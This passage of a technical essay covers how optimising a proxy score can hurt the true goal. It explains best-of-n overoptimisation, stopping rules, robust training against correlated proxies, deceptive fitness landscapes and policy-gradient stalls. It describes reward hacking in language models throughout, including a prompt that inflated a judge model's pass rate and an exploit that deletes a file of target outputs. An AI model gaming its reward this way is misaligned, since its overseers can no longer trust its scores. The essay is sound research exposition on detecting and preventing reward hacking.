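| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
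| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks good because it ranks the two common answers correctly and its correlation with the goal is 0.88 across the model's answers. Its one serious mistake is on an answer that appears once in 50 samples.

Under best-of-n sampling, the system returns the second answer only if all n samples are that answer, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. It returns the third answer if that appears at all, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the first. Weighting the goal values by these probabilities gives an expected goal value of 0.4 + 0.5·0.98ⁿ − 0.3·0.49ⁿ. Wahi uses the same method for a larger example.

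| Samples (n) | Chance of returning the third answer | Expected score | Expected goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The first few samples help because they replace the second answer with the first. By n = 4 the second answer is rarely selected, and from then on extra samples mostly replace the first answer with the third. From n = 19 the result is worse than a single unselected answer, even though the expected score has risen at every step. The score mistakenly puts the third answer ahead of the first by only 0.02, but best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 20 would have the same effect.

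The effect of selection on the goal depends on how common the exploit is. In Wahi's example, which has five outputs, the average goal value without selection is 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare outputs, the expected goal value rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as selection increases. When the proxy's largest error is on the most common output, the goal value falls from the start. Errors on rare outputs are more misleading, because a designer who tests a small amount of selection will see an improvement.

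The score can also rise without any progress towards the goal. Wahi reports that in a deployed system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The prompt had acquired vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

Researchers measured goal scores that rise and then fall in language models before they had much theory to explain the pattern. The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). People cannot rate enough answers to trace a whole curve, so experiments of this design use one reward model in place of the goal and train a second, the proxy, on its judgments. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues found that the goal score rose and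 then fell as they optimised the proxy. The effect was weaker with larger reward models and more training data.

### How many times can the goal turn?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that, under best-of-n and related methods, the goal can change direction only once as the score is pushed up. A single turn makes stopping at the peak a manageable problem. The paper replaces each proxy score with its percentile among the model's outputs, so that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that no two outputs share a score, that goal values are bounded, and that the selection method shifts probability steadily towards higher percentiles as its setting, such as n, increases. Best-of-n meets this last condition because the percentile u of the chosen output has density n·uⁿ⁻¹.

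They conclude that the expected goal value changes direction at most once. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking, and a fall followed by a rise reward grokking.

The theorem is stated for any bounded goal, and in that form it is false. In one counterexample, four outputs in order of rising score have probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.099 and 0.001 and goal values 0, 1, 0 and 1. The expected goal value is 0.401 at n = 1, rises to 0.607 at n = 3, falls to 0.054 at n = 50 and climbs back to 0.632 at n = 1,000. The proof applies a result about averaging a fixed function, but the function it averages changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds with the added condition that the goal value switches between rising and falling at most once as the proxy score rises. The three-answer example meets this condition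 because its goal values, in order of rising score, are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a test that predicts which curve to expect from whether goal value is rising or falling at the very bottom and top of the ranking. The test can fail for best-of-n too. For example, if goal value peaks a tenth of the way up the ranking and declines steadily from there, drawing a second sample already does harm, although the test predicts a rise before the fall.

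Their method for stopping in time, HedgeTune, needs a set of outputs with both a proxy score and a goal score, perhaps from human raters or from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every output. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and writes r(u) for the goal value at percentile u. It then solves for the n at which one more step of selection neither helps nor hurts:

∫ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

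The same calculation works for two gentler forms of selection. Soft best-of-n picks randomly among the n samples, favouring high scores by an amount the user can adjust. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt with a small language model and made the proxy disagree with the goal only among the top-scoring answers. When the disagreement was limited to the top 5 per cent, well-tuned soft selection gave an expected goal value about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n, starting at roughly 50 samples. In a second test, they trained small proxy reward models on the judgments of a larger one, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning the selection method avoided the fall in goal value when a proxy led to hacking, but the best setting was no selection when a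 proxy conflicted with the goal from the start.

Instead of relying on the theorem, a designer can estimate the whole curve over n from the labelled outputs with little extra computation. But this estimate can miss rare exploits. In the three-answer example, a set of 50 labelled answers has a 36 per cent chance of missing the third answer. The estimated curve would then rise forever, and the designer would conclude that more samples are always better.

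### Running out of room

Best-of-n picks from a fixed pool of outputs, but training changes the policy itself. Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why the goal can rise and then fall during training. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps again counting for less. The possible policies then form a solid with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the goal is less than 90 degrees, this movement raises both at first.

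Eventually the policy reaches one of the flat sides and has to move along it. The direction along that side that raises the proxy fastest may point away from the goal, and then performance on the goal falls. Each time the policy reaches another side, it turns again and gains less proxy reward per unit of distance.

A simple example of a cleaning robot shows how a goal can rise and then fall as its proxy is pushed up. Let x be the amount of tidying the robot does and y the amount of scrubbing. Scrubbing takes twice as long, and the robot has 3 units of time, so x + 2y can be at most 3. The proxy is x + y, but the owner cares only about y. Starting from zero, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to increase x and y at the same rate, which also raises the goal. Time runs out at x = 1 and y = 1, where the proxy is 2 and the goal is 1. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing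 scrubbing with tidying. It ends at x = 3 and y = 0, where the proxy is 3 and the goal is back at 0.

The proxy in this example does not get worse during training. Tidying and scrubbing conflict only once the robot has no time to spare. Testing a reward on weak policies can therefore miss a conflict that appears once a policy has used up the easy improvements.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a designer who can bound the angle between proxy and goal by θ. Training should stop when the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. Until then, no goal within θ of the proxy can have started to fall.

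In the cleaning example, the true angle is 45 degrees and the proxy's length is 1.41, so the threshold is 1. The robot gains 1.41 per unit of distance at first and 0.45 after its time runs out, so the rule stops it at the right point. If the designer had wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.25 and the robot would have continued to the end.

The tests of these ideas used small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and proxies made by blending two random reward functions. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases. This figure isn't an estimate for real rewards, whose errors are not random blends. Skalse and colleagues mention a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

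The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any goal within the angle might fall, even if the actual goal would have kept rising. It also requires the designer to measure how far the policy has moved, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. It therefore suits cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement.

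### Training against every goal that fits the proxy

More recent work changes the training objective rather than relying only on stopping at the right time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) start from a reference policy, such as a model before reinforcement learning, and measure the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the situations that policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a policy with less true reward than the reference. Their remedy, ORPO, penalises the policy for drifting from the reference. A later section covers such penalties.

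Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst of all the true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. The worst case turns out to have an exact formula. If the true reward really has correlation r with the proxy, and the policy stays within situations the reference can reach, its improvement over the reference is at least

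r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²).

Here P is the policy's average proxy reward, scaled so that the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and χ² measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference's. The improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The first term is the part of the true reward that the proxy captures. The second is the largest loss that the rest of the true reward could cause.

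The formula is informative for the three-answer example, where r is 0.88. For a model that always returns the third answer, it guarantees that the goal value falls by no more than 0.34, which is exactly the actual fall, from 0.743 to 0.4. For a model that always returns the first, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.11, and the actual gain is 0.16. A designer using the formula would therefore choose the first answer, although the third scores higher. The penalty for the third is large because the reference model rarely gives it, and the correlation is weak evidence about rare answers.

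Liu and colleagues compared their method, Max-Min, with ORPO in five simulated tasks. The figures are scaled so that the reference policy gets 0. The worst cases exclude situations that the reference policy never reaches, where the correlation puts no limit on the loss.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
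| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min has a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks, often by a very wide margin, but earns less true reward in three of them. The comparison of true rewards favours ORPO, because it used the setting that did best on the true reward, which a designer normally can't see. Even so, ORPO ended below the reference policy in the pandemic task, which is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

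Every worst case in the table is below zero, so even Max-Min doesn't guarantee an improvement on the reference. A variant comes closer by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task. Among such rewards, its worst case is a gain of 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic one. When Liu and colleagues evaluated it with the features of the true reward, including some left out of training, the worst cases became losses of 0.12 and 0.17. The guarantee therefore depends on the designer having listed every feature that affects the true reward.

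All of this also depends on r, which a designer has to estimate or guess. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r for each task and kept the one with the best worst case. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Setting r too high can make the worst case much worse. A traffic policy trained with r set to 0.9 had a worst case of about −95,000 when they evaluated it at 0.3, against −268 for one trained at 0.3. They suggest starting with a moderate value if nothing is known.

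Measuring r on labelled outputs does not reliably solve this problem, because the sample can miss the same rare errors that cause HedgeTune to fail. If a sample from the three-answer example does not contain the third answer, the proxy and the goal are perfectly correlated in that sample. The estimate of r is then 1, and the part of the formula that protects against the third answer vanishes.

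## Checking whether the score draws search towards poor solutions

A score can rank every candidate exactly as the goal does and still lead a search to a poor one, as the four-bit trap did. The second check on a reward is therefore to find out where its early improvements lead. Theorists of genetic algorithms studied this problem in the 1980s and early 1990s. Their central idea was that a search gathers information about groups of similar candidates before individual ones, so the average scores of those groups can lead it to a poor candidate.

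### Schemata and building blocks

A simple genetic algorithm copies the strings in its population in proportion to their scores, then exchanges segments between pairs of parents (crossover) and mutates a few bits. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) explains the theory of how this finds good strings. The theory uses schemas, which are templates such as 1\*\*0. An asterisk stands for either bit value, so 1\*\*0 matches 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. A schema's order is the number of positions it fixes, here two, and its fitness is the average score of the strings that match it.

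Every string of n bits matches 2ⁿ schemata, because a schema can either fix each position or leave it open. Scoring one 20-bit string therefore gives a little evidence about more than a million schemata. In a random population, about half the strings match any given schema of order one, but probably none match a given schema of order 20, so the algorithm gets good estimates for low-order schemata long before it does for high-order ones.

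According to the building blocks hypothesis, which dates back to Holland's 1975 work, a genetic algorithm first favours low-order schemata with high average scores, then uses crossover to join them into longer ones. For example, crossing 1100 with 0011 in the middle produces 1111. This works if good short schemata are parts of good long ones. In schema theory, a score is deceptive when the low-order averages instead favour bit values that the best string lacks.

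### The minimal deceptive problem

Goldberg's minimal deceptive problem, from 1987, needs only two bits. One version has these scores:

| String | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Strings that start with 0 average 2.5 and strings that start with 1 average 2, although the best string is 11. The second position isn't misleading, since strings that end in 1 average 3 and strings that end in 0 average 1.5. With two bits, both positions can't be misleading at once, because if the averages favoured 0 in both, adding the two inequalities would show that 00 scores more than 11.

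Suppose a genetic algorithm uses these scores on a very large population that begins with equal numbers of the four strings. It picks parents in proportion to their scores, always crosses them between the two bits, and uses no mutation. The table shows what happens to the strings that start with 1.

| Generation | Share starting with 1 | Their average score | Average score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
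| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 44% | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 48% | 3.10 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 56% | 3.47 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 79% | 3.93 | 2.02 |

The misleading average delays the search by one generation. Selection eliminates 10 because it scores 0. Crossover makes some new copies, but most strings that start with 1 are now 11. Their average score rises above that of the strings that start with 0, and 11 then fills the population.

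However, if only 30 per cent of the bits at each position are ones at the start, the same calculation ends with a population of 00. A rare 11 scores higher than its neighbours, but nearly all its partners are 00, and crossing the two produces 01 and 10. When almost every string is 00, 11 can spread only if crossover separates the two bits in fewer than a quarter of matings. Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* later extended the analysis of deception to include this kind of disruption.

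### Deception of higher order

Longer strings can mislead a search more thoroughly. Liepins and Vose (1991), in *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, call a score deceptive of order m if there is an inferior string that wins every comparison between schemata that fix the same m or fewer positions. In a fully deceptive score, the complement of the best string wins every comparison except the one between complete strings. The four-bit trap is fully deceptive:

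| Positions fixed | Average with zeros in them | Average with ones in them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

Templates that mix zeros and ones do worse than templates with only zeros, so statistics on any three bits still favour 0000.

These averages depend on the size of the scores, while a hill climber's path depends only on their order. If 1111 scored 8 instead of 4, the averages for ones would be 1.625, 2.25 and 4 at the first three orders, all higher than the averages for zeros, so the score would no longer be deceptive in the schema sense. But a hill climber that compares all its neighbours would still end at 0000 from 11 of the 16 starting points, because no comparison between neighbours would change. Whether a score misleads a search therefore depends on which information the search uses.

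Whether a score misleads search also depends on the encoding. Liepins and Vose give a formula for a fully deceptive score on strings of any length above two, then recode the strings so that every schema comparison favours the best one. In the new code, the best string and the deceptive attractor differ by a single bit. Liepins and Vose could construct this code because they already knew the best string, but Forrest and Mitchell caution that finding one for a real problem is usually intractable.

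To make longer test problems, researchers join short deceptive functions end to end and add up their scores. Ten four-bit traps make a 40-bit problem with a maximum score of 40. A hill climber that compares all its neighbours solves each trap with probability 5/16, so it solves all ten only about once in 113,000 random starts, but its average final score is about 33. Someone who saw only the scores might think it had nearly succeeded, although on average it gets every bit wrong in about seven of the ten traps.

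Deb and colleagues made the blocks harder with a six-bit version in which 000000 and 111111 are both best, and each of the 20 strings with three ones is a deceptive attractor. Joining five such blocks gives 32 best strings among about five million local optima. They call the deception in such problems bounded because it never involves more than one block at a time. A search given the correct grouping of bits could solve the blocks separately.

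### Is deception what makes a problem hard?

The title of Das and Whitley's 1991 paper, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*, states one side of the ensuing dispute. The claim has some logic to it, because if no average misleads, a search can settle each position separately by checking whether strings with a 1 there score higher on average than strings with a 0. The view has lasted, and Gravina and colleagues explicitly follow it in treating deception as the intuitive definition of a hard problem.

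The needle in a haystack, where only the string of all ones scores, is a simple counterexample. At every position, strings with a 1 have a very slightly higher average score than strings with a 0, so all the averages point towards the needle. But for 40 bits the difference is about two in a trillion, and a search would have to come close to finding the needle by chance before it could measure a difference that small. The averages are therefore too hard to estimate to guide the search.

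Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, criticised the theory on different grounds. The usual analysis averages a schema's score over all the strings that match it, whereas a genetic algorithm evaluates only the ones in its current population, which selection has already altered. This difference reverses the ranking in the two-bit calculation, where strings that start with 1 have the lower average over all strings but the higher average in the population from the first generation onwards.

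Forrest and Mitchell found experimental evidence that a problem can be hard for other reasons. They studied functions designed by Tanese, which score a 32-bit string by summing 32 terms. Each term adds or subtracts a fixed amount, depending on whether a particular set of eight bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Tanese set the signs so that at least one string gains from every term. A schema that fixes fewer than eight bits has an average score of exactly zero, so low-order schemata give no information, right or wrong.

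The genetic algorithm did badly on these functions, and hill climbing with restarts did better. Forrest and Mitchell suspected that the terms overlapped too much, since each bit belonged to about eight of them and a change that satisfied one term would violate others. They kept the 32 terms but spread them over 128 bits, so that each bit belonged to about two terms. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 that found the best string, and the average best score as a percentage of the maximum.

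| String length | Genetic algorithm | Same, without crossover | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0 (88.1%) | 0 (88.4%) | 0 (95.4%) |
| 128 bits | 19 (99.97%) | 17 (99.85%) | 20 (100%) |

The problem was far easier with longer strings, even though there were vastly more of them to search. Turning off crossover made little difference at either length, as one would expect if there were no useful short templates to combine. Forrest and Mitchell also proved that these functions cannot be fully deceptive. Whether they are deceptive at all depends on how one treats ties between schemata, which the standard definitions do not cover.

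They note that genetic algorithms also easily solve many deceptive problems, for example when the deception is slight. Jones and Forrest's *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms* likewise distinguishes easy deceptive problems from difficult non-deceptive ones. Deception is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a problem to be hard. This evidence seems decisive against the claim in Das and Whitley's title, though deception remains one common source of difficulty.

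Forrest and Mitchell raised another objection that matters more in practice. Most definitions of deception are about missing the single best string, but many users only want a good one. If the second-best peak is worth nearly as much as the best, a search that ends there is good enough for those users.

### The Royal Road

A striking counterexample came from functions designed to be easy. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1991) set out to design landscapes in which crossover could join short building blocks into longer ones until it produced the best string. In the simplest version, a string has eight blocks of eight bits and earns 8 points for each block of all ones. This function is not deceptive, because changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the score.

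*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest) compares a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, using 200 runs of each.

| Method | Average evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 |

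The two methods that failed move only when changing one bit raises the score. A block with six ones scores the same as a block with none, so usually no single change raises it. Random-mutation hill climbing flips one bit at a time and keeps the change if the score is at least as high, which lets it drift across these plateaus. It takes about 301 evaluations on average to complete a single block. Completing all eight takes more than eight times as many, a predicted 6,549, because flips inside finished blocks are wasted.

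The genetic algorithm was ten times slower, at least partly because of hitchhiking. Only about 3 per cent of random 64-bit strings contain a finished block. When such a string appears in a population that mostly scores 0, selection makes many copies of it, including any zeros outside the block, which add nothing to the score. Before long almost every string has zeros in the same places, so crossover can rarely replace them with ones. Zeros close to the finished block are the hardest to remove because crossover seldom separates neighbouring bits.

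Mitchell and colleagues calculated how fast a genetic algorithm could be without this problem. Their idealised version is given information about which blocks matter, generates a new random string each time and instantly saves any new block it finds. It would need about 700 evaluations, roughly a ninth of the hill climber's total. No real algorithm has that information, but the comparison suggests that the actual algorithm lost its advantage by selecting too strongly and too early.

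Later experiments support this. Hitchhiking fell significantly with 24 irrelevant bits between the blocks, a larger population of 2,000 and a smaller reward for each advance. On a 128-bit version with similarly reduced rewards, the genetic algorithm reached the intermediate levels much faster than the hill climber and got to the third of four levels about twice as often, though neither method finished within a million evaluations.

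Some of these results apply to any search that favours high scores. If the search copies an early success too quickly, it also copies that success's accidental features and stops trying alternatives. This can happen even when the score has no misleading slopes.

### Mediocre answers in AI training

Schema theory does not apply directly to language models, because training doesn't recombine answers by crossover. The closest counterpart is a result about policy gradient in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines which answers gain probability during training, and how errors in the reward affect how fast the true reward rises.

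Their theory covers a model that responds to one prompt with one of a finite number of answers. The model is a softmax policy, which means that it gives each answer y a number s(y) and chooses that answer with probability proportional to eˢ⁽ʸ⁾. In the simplest case, the model can adjust each number independently. Training then changes s(y) at the rate

p(y)·(r(y) − V),

where p(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the model's current average reward. An answer therefore gains quickly only if it is both better than average and already common.

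Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, and a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 per cent. Another 79 answers have a reward of −1 and a probability of 1 per cent each. The average reward is −0.62, so the best answer's reward is 1.62 above average and the mediocre answer's is 1.42 above. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, while the mediocre answer's rises at 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.284. Because probabilities have to add up to one, the mediocre answer's faster rise makes the best answer less probable, even though the best answer has the highest reward and the training is following that reward exactly.

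Once the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, its average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer then scores only 0.2 above average and is extremely rare, so training hardly changes its probability. Training has stalled, though improvement is still possible.

If the reward wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the average would be −0.98 and the best answer would gain probability from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that, for any length of time T, if the best answer's starting probability is small enough, training on the true reward takes at least T longer to get close to the maximum than training on the reward with this error. The theorem assumes that every answer except the best and the mediocre one is worse than the starting average.

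"Arbitrarily long" can mislead here, because the training times with and without the error both grow as the best answer becomes rarer. If the best answer has starting probability p, the proof shows that the time with the error grows no faster than 1/p, and the time without it grows at least as fast as 1/p raised to the power 14/13. Making the best answer a million times rarer therefore increases the guaranteed ratio between the two times only about threefold. The real ratio may grow faster, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

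The same analysis leads to a classification of reward errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the reward | Usual effect | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores more than the best one | Training may favour the bad answer, which is reward gaming | Harmful |
| A bad answer that is more common than the best one gets a middling score | Training may stall on the bad answer | Harmful |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the starting average | The answer gains no probability, so little changes unless it was the best one | Benign |
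| A very improbable answer gets a wrong score | Little changes during a limited amount of training | Benign |
| A mediocre answer that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Training avoids stalling on it | Beneficial |

Comparing the score with the goal could not show this. Skalse and colleagues' guarantees cover whether a higher proxy score can go with a lower true value. A reward can satisfy them while training remains stuck for a very long time. Conversely, an error that misranks a mediocre answer can speed up training.

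The theory makes several simplifications. The policy is linear, so each answer's number is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas a real language model is a deep network whose features change as it learns. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps instead of estimating it from samples. There is only one prompt, so progress on one task can't help or hinder another. Shang and colleagues found similar stalls in small experiments with sampled gradients, but the theorem has not been extended to that case.

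Real models also treat some answers as similar, so raising the probability of one raises the probability of others. If the best and the mediocre answer share features, the model can be drawn to the mediocre one and still reach the best one. If their features are opposed, the model takes longer to reach the best answer and may never do so. This resembles the evolutionary result that an encoding can make a trap harmless by placing the best string next to the attractor, but the resemblance is only an analogy.

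The mechanism also differs from that of the four-bit trap, where the climber was stuck because every neighbouring string scored less. In the simplest case of the softmax model, all answers are equally close to one another, and the stall comes entirely from the starting probabilities. This is more like hitchhiking, where an early success crowds out alternatives before the search has learned enough about them. So nobody can judge such a reward without looking at the model it will train. The same reward may work well for a model that already produces the best answer often and stall another that rarely does.

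### When partial credit hurts

Designers often give partial credit so that a model has something to learn from before it can do the whole task. Shang and colleagues tested this on prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, where the goal was to follow both. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with either a partial reward, which gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, or an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

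When the model started out much more likely to follow one instruction than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model started out following the two instructions at similar rates, both rewards tended to work well.

The softmax model's formula suggests why. Suppose a model follows the easy instruction 60 per cent of the time and the hard one 2 per cent of the time, independently, and for simplicity has only four possible answers, "both", "easy only", "hard only" and "neither". Under partial credit, the average reward is 0.31. "Easy only" has a probability of 0.588 and a reward 0.19 above average, so its number rises about 13 times as fast as the number for "both", which has a probability of 0.012. Under the all-or-nothing reward, "easy only" is slightly below average and "both" is the only answer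 whose number rises. If the model instead followed each instruction 20 per cent of the time, partial credit would raise the number for each one-instruction answer only 1.5 times as fast as the number for "both".

Partial credit can still be a good choice when starting rates are unequal. In some of Shang and colleagues' other experiments, the model quickly learned both instructions with partial credit despite very unequal starting rates, and the all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed in the same setting. The model also can't learn from an all-or-nothing reward if it never produces a fully correct answer, because every answer then scores 0. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and others in which it was best in such cases to start with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing later.

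A designer can make a rough version of this calculation before training by sampling a few hundred answers from the starting model, sorting them into kinds and computing each kind's average reward. Multiplying each kind's frequency by the amount its reward exceeds the overall average shows roughly which kind training is likely to favour first. If an unwanted kind has by far the largest product, the designer could lower its reward or start with a model that produces the wanted kind more often. This is an inference from the simplified theory, so it would be sensible to check it with a short training run.

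### From stalls to exploits

If a score is deceptive or attracts search to mediocre answers, we can expect the search to stop short of the score's best point. On joined traps, it reaches a fairly high score with most blocks wrong. In training, it may produce a model that follows only one of two instructions. We can also predict some reward gaming this way. If an exploit is easy to find and earns partial credit early, the search may settle on it even though doing the task as intended would eventually score higher, as happened with the Minecraft crafting table.

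Neither idea can show that the score's best point is bad, because schema averages, slopes and learning rates are all computed from the score and the search, without reference to the goal. A smooth reward that leads to a worthless answer would therefore pass every test for deception.

Recoding the candidates, adding partial credit and lowering the reward for mediocre answers can all help a search reach the score's best point sooner, so it is safer to compare the score with the goal before trying any of them.

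## Estimating how soon search will find an exploit

An exploit with the highest score does harm only if the search reaches it. In the second reading of the four-bit trap, the (1+1) EA stayed at the intended string for 256 rounds on average before it found the exploit. Theorists have calculated such waits for several artificial landscapes, and their formulas show how much the wait depends on how the search generates new candidates.

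### Crossing a valley

Much of this theory concerns the Jump function. In *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics*, Bambury, Bultel and Doerr (2022) call it the most-studied benchmark with local optima. Its score is the number of ones in a string of n bits, except that strings with at least one zero but fewer than k zeros get a negative score, where k is the jump size. With 100 bits and a jump size of 5, the score rises until the string has 95 ones, is negative for 96 to 99 ones, and reaches its maximum of 100 when every bit is a one.

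The (1+1) EA reaches 95 ones in well under a thousand rounds on average. It then rejects every child with 96 to 99 ones, so it can improve only by flipping all five zeros in the same round and leaving the 95 ones alone. In general, k particular bits all flip with probability (1/n)ᵏ, and the other n − k bits all stay the same with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. An event with probability p per round takes 1/p rounds on average, so the expected wait is

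nᵏ·(1 − 1/n)⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾.

For 100 bits, the wait is about 27,000 evaluations at jump size 2, 2.7 million at jump size 3 and 26 billion at jump size 5. Hardly any run avoids it through a lucky start. Doerr and Kötzing (2021), in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy*, prove that the chance of never having to cross the valley is of the order of 2⁻ⁿ, whatever the jump size.

The longest possible jump flips every bit in the string. The full-length trap function, a single trap that covers all n bits, requires this jump when the (1+1) EA is at the string of all zeros. The expected running time from there is Θ(nⁿ), or within constant factors of nⁿ. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) explains why no score can be worse for this algorithm: every child has a probability of at least n⁻ⁿ of being the best string. With 20 bits, nⁿ is about 10²⁶ rounds, although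 there are only about a million possible strings.

A trap of the same size takes longer to escape in a longer string. If the four-bit trap is one of ten in a 40-bit string, each bit flips with probability 1/40 instead of 1/4, and an escape that changes nothing else takes about 6.4 million rounds instead of 256. For m joined traps of k bits each, *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (2024) gives an upper bound on the order of (mk)ᵏ ln m for solving all of them.

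### The wait as a margin of safety

If a designer is content with 95 ones and the string of all ones is an exploit, the time the search spends waiting at the edge of the valley is a margin of safety. This is an inference, since the theorists who derived these formulas wanted the search to reach the best string.

Faster computers only slightly reduce the margin, measured in bits. At a thousand evaluations per second, the (1+1) EA takes 27 seconds to cross a valley of jump size 2, 44 minutes for jump size 3 and 300 days for jump size 5. Each further bit multiplies the wait by about 100, so a thousandfold increase in speed lets the search jump only one or two bits further in the same time.

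The average wait overstates the safety margin, because the chance of success is the same in every round and so about one run in ten finds the exploit within the first tenth of that wait. At jump size 3, a run of 100,000 evaluations has about a 4 per cent chance of finding the exploit, but a hundred such runs have a 98 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Monitoring the score gives no warning, because it stays at 97 until the round in which it reaches 100.

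The formula also assumes that only one string lies beyond the valley. Bambury and colleagues doubt that real problems require such an exact jump, and they propose a version in which the valley ends before the best string. For example, a search might stop at 90 ones and need to reach 93. It can flip any three of the ten zeros, so there are 120 ways to cross, and the expected wait falls from 2.7 million rounds to about 21,000. Exploits in real systems are probably closer to this version. Many different programs would delete a file of target outputs, and the wait depends on the total probability of producing any of them.

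### Larger steps and crossover

The standard mutation rate of 1/n suits small steps. For a jump of k bits, the best fixed rate is about k/n, but a designer would have to know k to choose it. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* proposes heavy-tailed mutation, which doesn't require knowing k. In each round, the algorithm draws a number a from a distribution in which large values are uncommon but not negligible, then flips each bit with probability a/n. The table gives the expected wait at the edge of the valley when n = 100. The heavy-tailed column assumes that a lies between 1 and 50 and has probability proportional to 1/a¹·⁵.

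| Jump size | Rate 1/n | Heavy-tailed | Rate k/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 | 33,000 | 18,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 1.7 million | 710,000 |
| 5 | 26 billion | 1.8 billion | 420 million |

Heavy-tailed mutation is slightly slower to cross the narrowest valley, but it crosses the widest one 14 times faster without any information about its width. A designer who switches to it because a search has stalled also shortens the time the search takes to find distant exploits.

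Crossover can shorten the wait much more. If two parent strings each have 95 ones and no zeros in the same place, they differ in ten positions, and at each of these one parent has a one. A child that takes each bit from either parent at random gets all ten ones with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. For jump size k, the probability is 1/4ᵏ, whatever the length of the string.

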